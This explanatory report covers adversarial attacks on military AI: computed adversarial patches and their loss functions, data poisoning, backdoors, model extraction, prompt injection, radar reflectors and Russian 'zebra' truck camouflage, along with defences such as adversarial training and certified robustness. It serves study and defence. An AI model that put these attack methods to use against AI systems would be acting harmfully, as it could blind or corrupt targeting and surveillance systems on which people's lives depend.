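# Adversarial Attacks on Military AI and the Defences Against Them: Isolation, Redundancy, Blockchain and Red-Teaming

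## Military AI systems and the points where they can be attacked

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or misbehave by manipulating its inputs, its training data, the model itself or its surroundings. Researchers have studied such attacks for more than a decade, mostly on civilian software. Armed forces now use AI to recognise targets, steer drones, rank intelligence and defend networks, so an enemy gains if these systems fail. An enemy might paint a vehicle so that a drone's software overlooks it, or insert false records into the database that a targeting system uses.

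Much less is known about how well such attacks work in the field than in the laboratory. Introducing a test programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Bastian (2025) said in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody had yet practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. Bastian also described the security risks of AI systems already on the battlefield as unknown, because nobody was testing those systems under realistic attack. The lack of demonstrations in early 2025 was therefore poor evidence that the systems were safe.

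### Four kinds of system

Target recognition is the oldest of the four uses discussed here. A recognition model marks objects such as trucks, tanks and people in images from an ordinary camera, a thermal camera or a radar. In a drone, the same kind of model can also handle terminal guidance, in which the drone's software keeps the target in view and steers towards it during the last stretch of flight. Jamming is a major reason for doing this on board. A pilot who loses the radio link can no longer steer, so engineers give the drone enough autonomy to finish a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control. Bastian also points to remotely operated gun turrets that aim themselves. One drawback of putting a model on a drone is that the enemy may recover the wreck with the model still inside.

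Decision support systems are further from the weapon. They collect information, rank it and suggest what a commander might do next. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* describes a system that combines surveillance, intelligence and other data.

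Maven had its largest known test in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and the opening pace at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

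Accounts differ on how much of this work a language model did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This matters for security because people have a better chance of catching a false lead if the model only flags places for an analyst.

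According to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026), Russia, China and Israel are also building similar tools, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

Language models also run on classified networks as general assistants, where staff can use them to summarise reports, search archives and draft plans. In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared seven more AI vendors for its most highly classified networks, bringing the total to eight. Kane and Chaudhry stress that these models differ greatly from older, narrow ones. A narrow model does one task and stays fixed after release, so a thorough test can remain valid for years, whereas a general model does many tasks and its makers replace it often. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the adoption of leading models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to find out how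 each new version fails.

The fourth use is defending computer networks. Here the language model is an agent, which means it can act through software tools as well as write text. It reads logs and alerts, judges whether they point to an intruder, and may then block an address or disconnect a computer from the network. Armed forces publish little about how much they let such agents do without human approval. An intruder can attack the agent through the logs, because the intruder's actions leave traces there that the agent reads. If those traces mislead the agent, it may overlook the break-in or disconnect machines that the defenders need.

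### Training, inference and weights

All four kinds of system rest on machine learning. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input x (an image, say, or a passage of text) into an output y (a label, or more text). Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, the weights w, so one can write

y = f(x; w).

Nobody writes the weights by hand. During training, engineers assemble a large set of examples, each an input xᵢ with the correct answer yᵢ. A program runs the model on these examples, measures the errors and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the errors smaller. After many repetitions it settles on weights that give a low total error,

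Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where L measures how far the model's answer lies from the correct one. A language model learns in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the correct answer.

Inference is the use of the trained model on new inputs. The weights normally stay fixed at this stage. They are stored as a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

Training favours any pattern that lowers the model's error, whether or not a person would consider it sensible. If most of the tanks in the training images stand on mud, the model may rely partly on the mud to recognise them. Many adversarial attacks exploit this difference between what the engineers wanted the model to learn and what lowered its error.

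The two formulas also show what an attacker can target. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes x while the model is in use so that the model misses or misidentifies something. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the examples, though the term also covers false data in the files a finished model consults. An attacker who tampers with the examples or with w can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In model extraction, an attacker sends the model many inputs and studies the outputs, and may be able to reconstruct it.

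### One image, eight points of attack

A military AI system has many components besides the model. Bastian's diagram of such a system marks eight points where it can be attacked. The diagram runs from the system's surroundings through the sensors, the data store and the development environment to the software that runs the models in the field.

A reconnaissance drone might capture a frame showing a truck beside a line of trees. The model in service analyses the frame immediately, and engineers also keep it to train the next version. The diagram's numbering starts with the slower route, training.

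1. The scene, as training material. An enemy who expects the footage to end up in a training set can arrange what the drone films, so that the next model learns a false lesson from a genuine picture.
2. The sensor. Dazzling a camera with light or sending a false signal to a satellite-navigation receiver corrupts the data before any software has handled it.
3. The link from the sensor to the data store. Someone who breaks into this link can alter the frame, replace it or make it disappear.
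4. The database. Here the frame waits with its label, "truck". An intruder can change the picture or the label without going anywhere near the battlefield.
5. The model. An attacker with access to the weights can alter them directly, whether during training, during packaging or in the shared catalogue from which units obtain their models.
6. The inference feed, which is the stream of live data to a model in service. If frames arrive late, blurred or incomplete, the model's judgements get worse although the model itself is unchanged.
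7. The model's answers. By probing the running model, an attacker can extract information about it or recreate some of its training data. The truck's frame passes unharmed, but the enemy learns something that may help with a later attack.
8. The scene, as the deployed model sees it. The enemy places an adversarial patch on the truck (a printed or painted pattern computed to make an image-recognition model fail) or shows the trigger for a backdoor. The trigger does nothing unless somebody planted the backdoor earlier. A patch requires no such preparation inside the system.

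The diagram ends at the model's output, but a military decision involves further steps. The label "truck" may go on to a platform such as Maven, where software merges it with other reports before a person sees it. That person usually gets a label and perhaps a confidence score, but no explanation of which image features produced them. An attack that fools the model can still fail later, for instance if a radar or a second drone contradicts the false label. The false label can also seem more credible if the platform treats it as confirmation of an old report. Bastian complains that most earlier academic work ignores both the full pipeline and whether anyone could carry out the attack physically. A high success rate against an isolated model is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work against a fielded system.

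### Goals, knowledge and access

Security engineers describe attackers by their goals, knowledge and access. A defence that works against one combination of these may be useless against another.

An attacker may have a narrow goal, such as hiding one air-defence battery or making a model mistake a decoy for a tank. A broader attack may cause a recognition system to make so many errors that its operators switch it off, which could help the attacker more than any single deception. Other attackers want the system to keep working while they copy its weights or learn what its owner trained it to look for.

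Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can calculate how each small change to an input will alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and at most can submit inputs and observe the results. Many military cases fall in between. An enemy may know that a drone's software builds on a published model but not how the manufacturer modified it. Secrecy gives less protection than one might expect, because an attack built on one model sometimes transfers to another, which lets attackers practise on a substitute. Capturing a drone may also give an enemy white-box access to its model, unless the designers made the weights hard to read.

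Access comes in four main forms:

- Physical access means being able to alter the scene, reach the sensor or take possession of the equipment. In war the enemy nearly always has some of this, since the sensors point at the enemy.
- Supply-chain access means a position among the firms and public sources that provide data, models, software or chips.
- Network access means a connection to the system, whether through a legitimate account or a break-in.
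- Insider access belongs to the people who build, maintain or operate the system.

### How attacking the AI differs from jamming and hacking

Armies have long jammed radios and, for some decades, hacked each other's computers. Both can harm an AI system. Bastian sorts attacks by their means and their effect, in a grid of four cells. The DARPA programme excludes two of these: attacks such as jamming a radio to silence it, where both the means and the effect are electronic, and the use of AI to write better hacking tools, where only the means are new. It covers the two cells in which the AI itself goes wrong. One contains cyber or electronic attacks that cause a model to make errors, and the other contains attacks designed around the model's own weaknesses.

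Operators usually notice jamming because the link goes dead. A break-in is often harder to notice, but it usually depends on a specific flaw, such as a programming mistake or a stolen password, which defenders can correct once they find it. In an evasion attack, the camera can work and the software can run as written while the model returns a wrong label with high confidence. There may be no faulty code to repair, since the weakness is spread across the model's weights, and retraining takes time and can introduce new errors. Every drone that carries the same weights is likely to share the weakness.

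Attacks on AI overlap with conventional cyber and electronic attacks. An intruder who alters a training database has committed an ordinary break-in, which ordinary security measures can stop. Jamming can also be combined with an AI attack. When an enemy jams a drone's control link, the drone falls back on its own perception, which the enemy can then attack. According to Bastian, no published work as of March 2025 had combined physical, electronic, cyber and AI techniques into one such sequence.

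### Attack or error: the strike on Minab

AI systems also fail without being attacked. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which the leading models of the time invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model. A wrong output therefore does not prove that a system was attacked, and the most serious failure linked to military AI so far seems to have been an error.

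On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media gave higher figures, and no final count exists.

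Press reports that rely on unnamed American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen, CNN, July 2026) gives the fullest account of the first two. It reports that the military had believed the site to be a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that databases carried warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The evidence about AI is weaker. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, which shows only that they took the possibility seriously.

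Official findings have added little on this point. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Cohen found in July that the command was still holding it. No one had ordered the usual last stage of damage assessment either, in which analysts review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence. By October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased.

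The UN mission published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The American government rejected the report. The finding about the point of impact is consistent with press accounts that the missile was targeted using an old record.

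None of these accounts suggests that Iran tampered with the data. Minab is a case of error, and AI's share of the blame is still unsettled. It is relevant to adversarial attacks because an enemy could try to cause the same result. A forged record in a targeting database would get past the same hurried reviewers as an outdated one seems to have done, and Bresnick and Probasco warn that armed forces may adopt data corruption as a strategy. Determining whether a record was forged or just out of date would take the kind of detailed review that nobody had ordered by July. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the main danger lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

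Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes may well catch stale records, but if the checking software draws on the same database as the targeting software, a false entry could cause errors in both.

### The access each attack needs

An investigator who suspects an attack can start by asking who could have carried it out. The table lists what an attacker usually needs. Prompt injection, which applies only to language models, means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them.

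| Attack class | What the attacker changes or takes | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, including adversarial patches | The scene or signal that a deployed sensor records | Physical access to the scene or the sensor's field of view |
| Degraded inference feed | Live data on its way to the model | Network access, or a transmitter within range |
| Poisoning | Data that the model learns from or consults | Supply chain, network or insider; physical access can suffice if staged scenes become training data |
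| Backdoor | The model's hidden behaviour | Supply chain, network or insider to plant it; a way to put the trigger in the model's input later |
| Model extraction | A reconstruction of the model | The ability to send many queries, through a network, an insider or a captured device |
| Theft of weights | The model file itself | Network, insider or supply chain, or possession of a captured device |
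| Prompt injection | Text or other material that a language model reads | Any route by which outside material reaches the model, such as a web page or a captured document |

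## Deceiving sensors with patches, paint and decoys

An evasion attack requires no access to the target's computers. An army can repaint, cover or imitate its own vehicles and positions, and the enemy's camera then passes the misleading image to the model. Camouflage has always worked on human observers in this way. Machine vision also lets an engineer who has a copy of the model, or of a similar one, calculate which pattern will disrupt it most. Nearly all the laboratory evidence concerns such calculated patterns. The known cases from the war in Ukraine are cruder: striped trucks, tyres on aircraft wings and outlines painted on concrete.

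### How an attacker computes a patch

A program computes an adversarial patch by adjusting the patch's colours until the model fails. The model's weights, which training would adjust to suit the images, stay fixed.

Attackers usually target an object detector, a model that draws boxes on an image and gives each box an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is its confidence that the box contains any object. Software discards every box that scores below a threshold, commonly 0.5, so an attacker can hide a car by lowering the scores of all the boxes on it below the threshold.

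Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked an overhead car detector with a loss function that they adapted from earlier work on hiding people from surveillance cameras:

L(P) = max S(P) + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

Here P is the patch, meaning the colours of all its pixels, and a low L is good for the attacker.

- max S(P) is the highest objectness score that the detector still gives to any box in the image once the patch is in place. The attacker uses the highest score because one surviving box is enough to reveal the car.
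- NPS(P) is the non-printability score. For each pixel of the patch, the program measures how far its colour lies from the nearest colour a printer can reproduce, and adds up these distances.
- TV(P), the total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. It is low for a smooth patch and high for one that resembles static.
- δ and γ are weights that set how much printability and smoothness count against hiding the car.

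The program starts from random colours, calculates how a slight change in each of them would alter L, shifts them all in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. A patch fitted to a single photograph would be of little use outdoors, since the attacker cannot choose the drone's angle or the light. At every step the program therefore turns and resizes the patch and varies its brightness at random, so that it ends up minimising an average,

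E[L(P; x, t)],

where x is a photograph of the scene, t is a random change of view or light, and E is the average over both.

This averaging makes the attack much weaker. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the effect on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes, using 24 simulated overhead views of vehicles. A printable decal computed for a single view made the model lose the vehicle every time, and 26 percent of the vehicle's pixels disappeared from the model's output in places the decal did not cover. A single decal computed for all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded in 42 percent of the views. It removed only 3 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, so most of its effect came from covering part of the vehicle.

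Limits on colour and smoothness don't always weaken an adversarial patch, so a defender can't rely on the printer's limitations to defeat the attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight of the smoothness term in a purely digital test. Without the term, the patch lowered objectness scores by 33 percent on average. With a moderate weight the reduction rose to about 80 percent, and with a very high one it fell back to 47 percent as the patch faded to an almost uniform colour. Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours a particular printer could produce, then computed decals from those colours alone. The restriction made the decal stronger against three of the eleven models they tested and weaker against some others.

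### How much the attacker needs to know

All these calculations assume white-box access to at least one model. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how much an attacker loses without that access. Their 2022 report for the American research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, describes attacks on a small image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks, ships and dogs. The classifier labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. They attacked it with five levels of knowledge, each time changing every pixel slightly.

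| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the model's architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

In every case except the white-box one, the attacker trained a substitute model, computed the attack on it and relied on the attack transferring to the real model. Total secrecy preserved 10 percentage points of the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that scores 18 percent is close to useless, since random guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent. Blurring the substitute's training pictures, to imitate an enemy with different cameras, restored only another 2 points.

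The experiment probably overstates the danger to a fielded system, because an attacker who changes every pixel must first break into the data feed. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that the uniformity of the pictures had helped the black-box attacker, whose substitute model may have closely resembled the real one. Detectors can differ more from one another. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks computed on the detector YOLOv2 transferred poorly to another, Faster R-CNN, and vice versa. Secrecy may therefore protect some detectors better than it protected this classifier, but an army would have to test this on its own models.

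RAND also tried scrambling the pixels before they reached the classifier, in a way the attacker could not copy. This made the attacks much weaker, but accuracy on clean pictures dropped by 20 percent because scrambling destroys the local patterns such models use to recognise objects.

### From the screen to the field

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep and drove it through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of all three detectors. When they pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches disturbed the detectors only below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve the pattern clearly from higher up.

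RAND concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take patches at least the size of football fields, and that such attacks posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied. The test was weakened by its choice of detectors, since none had a category for Jeeps and two were not built for desert scenes.

Height matters because it determines how many pixels the patch occupies. Doubling the distance halves the patch's width in the image. Shrestha and colleagues designed for a case in which one camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal 2 metres wide spans about 36 pixels. Their digital design is 256 elements wide, so each pixel spans about seven elements, and the camera averages away any finer detail. In their simulation, the decal's success against one segmentation model fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at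 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 29 percent within 10 degrees of straight down to zero beyond 60 degrees.

Altitude alone still doesn't reliably predict whether a patch will work, because a better lens or sensor puts more pixels on the same truck. Du and colleagues filmed cars from a balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights are above the point where RAND's patches failed, but patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car roofs still worked. They cut the average detection scores of two cars in the street to between 20 and 34 percent of normal, and those of three cars in a car park to 21, 51 and 75 percent.

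Du and colleagues probably got the better result partly because they computed each patch from several hundred photographs of the place where they later tested it, whereas RAND's Jeep moved over varied ground. An army could tailor patches in the same way for vehicles hidden at a fixed depot, but not for a convoy on the move.

The patch position that works best in digital tests may not work best outdoors. Du and colleagues compared a patch on a car's roof with three printed strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips lowered detection scores by 81 percent and the roof patch by 71 percent. On a sunlit street, the roof patch did better, lowering the two cars' scores by 75 and 71 percent, compared with 57 and 25 percent for the strips.

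Woo and Lee describe the same reversal in 2026. They suggest that the strips must be positioned exactly relative to the car, so small placement errors and changes of view disrupt them, while a roof patch moves with the car. Only their digital measurements are new. Their table of physical results repeats the 2021 values and cites Du and colleagues, so the evidence for the reversal comes from a single field experiment with a handful of cars and a detector design from 2018.

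The digital ranking is not firm either. Woo and Lee also report mean average precision, a standard measure of how accurately a detector labels and locates objects. It fell from 56 percent to 6 percent with the roof patch and to 7 percent with the strips, so by this measure the roof patch was slightly more effective even in the digital test. Their finding that adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the calculation does not help the attacker also depends on the measure. It holds for objectness scores, but patches computed with weather effects reduced mean average precision further in every comparison they made.

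A larger difficulty is separating the effect of a patch's computed pattern from the effect of putting any odd object on a car. In Woo and Lee's test, a roof patch of random colours cut precision from 56 to 20 percent. Researchers can easily overrate a patch if they don't account for this, so Shrestha and colleagues tested every computed decal against an uncomputed one of the same size. Across four detectors, the computed decals made the model miss 3 to 7 percent of the vehicles it had found before, and the uncomputed ones 1 to 5 percent. The computed pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points. Results for segmentation models varied far more, and on the weakest of them the computed pattern added 60 points.

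Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, applied it to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it from the same position. In 21 pairs that matched the simulated range of heights, the decal never made the detector lose the vehicle. That does not prove a success rate of zero. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate p at which 21 failures in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time:

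(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133.

The simulated rate was 0.121, just below the bound. The experiment detected no transfer to the physical world, but if the printed decal worked at the simulated rate, 21 straight failures would still occur about 7 percent of the time, so the experiment was too small to exclude that rate. The bound applies to scale models photographed from almost directly above, and Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing it for full-size vehicles outdoors. The decal's only success came in a pair taken from closer than the simulated range, which fits the general finding that patches work only at short distances.

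RAND's pessimism about patches fits the long-range surveillance it studied. It applies less well to a cheap attack drone searching a road from low altitude, which may fly close enough to resolve a pattern on a truck.

### A detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND had another argument against patches on moving vehicles. If a patch fools the detector in 99 percent of frames, each frame has a 1 percent chance of revealing the vehicle. With a camera recording 30 frames a second, the first detection comes after an average of 100 frames, or about 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues considered this enough for well-designed software to build an accurate track of the vehicle.

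The sum assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, as the report acknowledges in a note. Neighbouring frames of a video show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle in nearly the same light, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Imagine an extreme case in which the outcome stays the same for 10 seconds, or 300 frames, before chance decides again. Over a long flight the detector still succeeds in 1 percent of frames, but those frames now come in solid blocks, and the average wait for the first block is more than 16 minutes. For a truck that is in view for only 10 seconds, the chance of escaping detection changes completely:

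- if every frame is independent, 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent;
- if one outcome holds for the whole 10 seconds, 99 percent.

Real flights fall somewhere between these two cases. A circling drone keeps changing its angle, which breaks up runs of errors. But the car-park results of Du and colleagues suggest that differences between cars persist. Averaged over a whole video, one car kept 21 percent of its normal score and another kept 75 percent, whereas random flicker from frame to frame would have given them similar averages.

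RAND's conclusion also depends on the software acting on isolated detections. Many false alarms last only a frame or two, so a designer might require three detections in a row before the system reports a target. If a patch hides the target in 99 percent of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the system would take about nine hours on average to get three detections in a row.

### Radar reflectors and cruder tricks

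Paint and printed patterns do not deceive radar. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected as the aircraft or satellite moves, and it works at night and through vegetation. The nearest equivalent of a patch is a corner reflector, a cheap three-sided reflective object that sends the radar pulse straight back. A reflector one foot wide can look as bright as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, which is enough to obscure things beside it.

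Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of vehicle in radar images, then added simulated reflections to the images. A reflection at the centre of each vehicle reduced the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent. Reflections at random places in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with centred reflections brought the score back up to 56 percent.

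Retraining can therefore make a known trick almost useless. However, the recovery applies only to the one size and position of reflector in the new training images, and RAND expected that larger or more numerous reflectors could obscure a scene entirely. They would also attract attention, because an analyst who saw a cluster of very bright spots would know that something man-made was there and could send a camera to look.

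Transmitters that send false echoes are a more serious threat to radar. They can deceive both the model and the human analyst, so an army that has them has little reason to attack only the model.

Crude methods also worked better in RAND's tests on intercepted speech. A model that identified Mandarin speakers from recordings was right 82 percent of the time. A computed disturbance, too faint for listeners to notice, lowered this to 70 percent. Plain static lowered it to 56 percent, and a reduced sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed attack, which was designed to defeat transcription, not speaker identification. Even so, the crude methods reduced accuracy considerably and, like paint, required no knowledge of the model.

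### Russia's striped trucks

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of army trucks painted with bold stripes. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 report reposted by Modern Ghana, quotes one caption that called the paint "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, zebra stripes and swirling leaf shapes, which extend over the wheels and tyres. Newdick compares them to the dazzle paint that the British navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's range and course.

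The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported in June that Ukraine was sending drones up to 200 kilometres to hit Russian supply trucks far behind the front. One model, the American-made Hornet, costs about $6,000. Its operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack by itself.

The stripes are out-of-distribution camouflage, which makes a truck look unlike anything in the model's training images. They do not appear to have been calculated against any particular model. Training reduces the model's errors on those images but gives little assurance about how it will behave on very different ones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that a model may fail on zebra-striped trucks because its training data are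 unlikely to include any. The painter needs no copy of the model, and the same stripes may work against several models at once. But without a copy to test on, the painter cannot know whether the stripes work, or improve them step by step.

Laboratory studies of computed patches roughly indicate what an uncomputed pattern can do. In digital tests by Du and colleagues, patches of random colours lowered objectness scores by 22 to 51 percent, while computed patches lowered them by 60 to 88 percent. The patches were much smaller than a whole painted truck, so the figures suggest only that painting a truck with an uncomputed pattern is a reasonable idea.

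Experts told RFE/RL that the paint could work for a short time. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that patterns missing from the drone's database would certainly affect its detector. Humphreys thought the tactic might be more effective than many people realise, but expected each design to work only briefly before Ukraine retrained its models on thousands of images of striped trucks and Russia changed the pattern. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed programme for battlefield technology, said that Russian forces kept testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was "continuously adapting too", but declined to give specifics.

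How much the stripes can achieve depends on how much of the attack is automated. A person recognises a striped truck immediately, and more easily than a dark green one. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and strike targets entirely on its own, but Brave1's spokesperson said that a human always authorises the strike. Humphreys's laboratory wrote in July that remote operators still flew the drones on the battlefield. If that is right, the paint can help mainly during an automated search, by keeping the software from flagging the truck to the operator. Newdick makes the same guess about its purpose.

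The stripes could also backfire. Newdick points out that engineers could train drones to hunt for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar and every match would be Russian. Infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, may barely detect the paint. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the effect depends partly on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, whether thermal cameras are used alongside ordinary ones, and whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

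No public data show whether drones find or hit striped trucks less often than plain ones. Pictures of destroyed striped trucks would not show whether the stripes work, because nobody outside the two armies knows how many striped trucks got through. The case does show that an army considers machine vision worth deceiving.

### Tyres, painted outlines and dummies

Russia had tried a similar method on aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers with old tyres spread over their wings. The tyres were presumably meant to confuse seekers in Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with stored images of the target. Tyres break up the outline on which this comparison depends. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying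 that that's a plane". Her remark confirms that the mechanism is plausible, but she was speaking about computer vision in general and did not say that tyres had caused any missile to miss a bomber.

Decoys make the model report a false target rather than overlook a real one. RFE/RL notes that Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A decoy can cause an attacker to waste an expensive weapon, and large numbers of decoys can keep the people who check the model's reports busy until they start to ignore the model.

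RAND did not test decoys in its experiments, so its doubts about hiding objects are not evidence about decoys. It did note that each decoy the defenders unmask gives them a labelled example for retraining. A successfully hidden vehicle gives them no such example, because a missed detection leaves no report to check. Decoys may be easier to produce than good patches, but defenders also discover them sooner.

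### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. Adversarial training looks for weights w that give a low error even on the worst version of each example:

minimise over w: Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + d; w), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all changes d no larger than ε.

Here d is a change to the image and ε is the largest change that the engineers allow. At each training step, a program first searches for the change that does the most harm, then adjusts the weights to resist it. If the search takes ten steps for every image, training takes roughly ten times as much computation. The finished model also tends to be less accurate on unaltered images.

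The model gains resistance to attacks like those it trained on. RAND's retrained radar detector is a simple case, since the team chose a reflector instead of searching for the most damaging one. For camera images, engineers can paste computed patches onto vehicles in the training images. Woo and Lee recommend placements that an enemy could achieve in practice, including strips around the vehicle, because a model that resists faint changes to every pixel may still fail on a bright patch in one spot.

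Another approach is to find the patch in the image and remove it before detection. Several published methods do this by locating areas of unusually sharp detail. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that these methods would work poorly against their decals, which contain little fine detail because they had to remain effective when printed and seen from a distance, but they did not test this.

Striped trucks are harder to account for because the number of possible patterns is unlimited. Newdick recalls Moore's warning that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on such problems and gain very little once a new pattern appeared. A model could instead learn to ignore surface colour and rely on shape, but it would then lose one of the features that separate army trucks from civilian ones. That is dangerous because Ukrainian drones look for targets on roads that civilian and military vehicles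 share. De Cubber told RFE/RL that military models must stay narrow, because a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses.

### Why a certificate does not cover a repainted truck

Testing a defence shows only that the attacks in the test failed, and a cleverer attacker may still succeed. Certified robustness instead provides a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer.

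Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain such a proof for a classifier. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise of strength σ to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer wins on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, a standard function in statistics. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values in the image. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, noise of strength 0.5 and a winning share of 99 percent give R ≈ 1.16. (In practice the software only estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error.)

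Suppose a truck fills 100 by 40 pixels of an image, and white stripes are painted over half of it. The paint changes 2,000 pixels, each with three colour values, so 6,000 values change. If each value rises by 0.7, the size of the change is 0.7 × √6,000 ≈ 54, more than forty times the certified limit. The proof remains correct, but it does not cover a change this large. Raising the limit to 54 would require noise of strength 23, many times the whole range from black to white, and no model could recognise anything through that.

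Other certificates cover changes limited in area rather than magnitude, which suits patches better. For example, the software might divide an image into 100 overlapping pieces, classify each one separately and count each result as a vote. If a patch of a given size can touch at most 20 pieces, it can move at most 20 votes from the winner to the runner-up. A lead of more than 40 votes is therefore safe from any patch of that size, whatever it looks like. The guarantee fails for a truck painted all over, because every piece that shows the truck also shows the paint.

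The software could still certify the picture of the striped truck, but the certificate would guarantee only that small further changes to the picture don't change the model's answer. If the model mistakes the truck for a patch of scrub, it would keep making that mistake after those changes.

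## Poisoned data, hidden backdoors and stolen models

Painted patterns work only while they are in a sensor's view. An enemy can also prepare months ahead by corrupting a model's training data, planting a backdoor in its weights, or copying the model to practise on. These attacks usually require more access than painting a truck, and the attacker may never learn whether they worked. But one success can affect every drone or workstation that runs the same model.

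### Where false data can enter

Training data is the largest target and the least inspected, because developers gather more images and text from public sources than anyone can check by hand. Many public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys a lapsed address can change what later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of one such collection, LAION-400M, at about $60. That share is around 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists.

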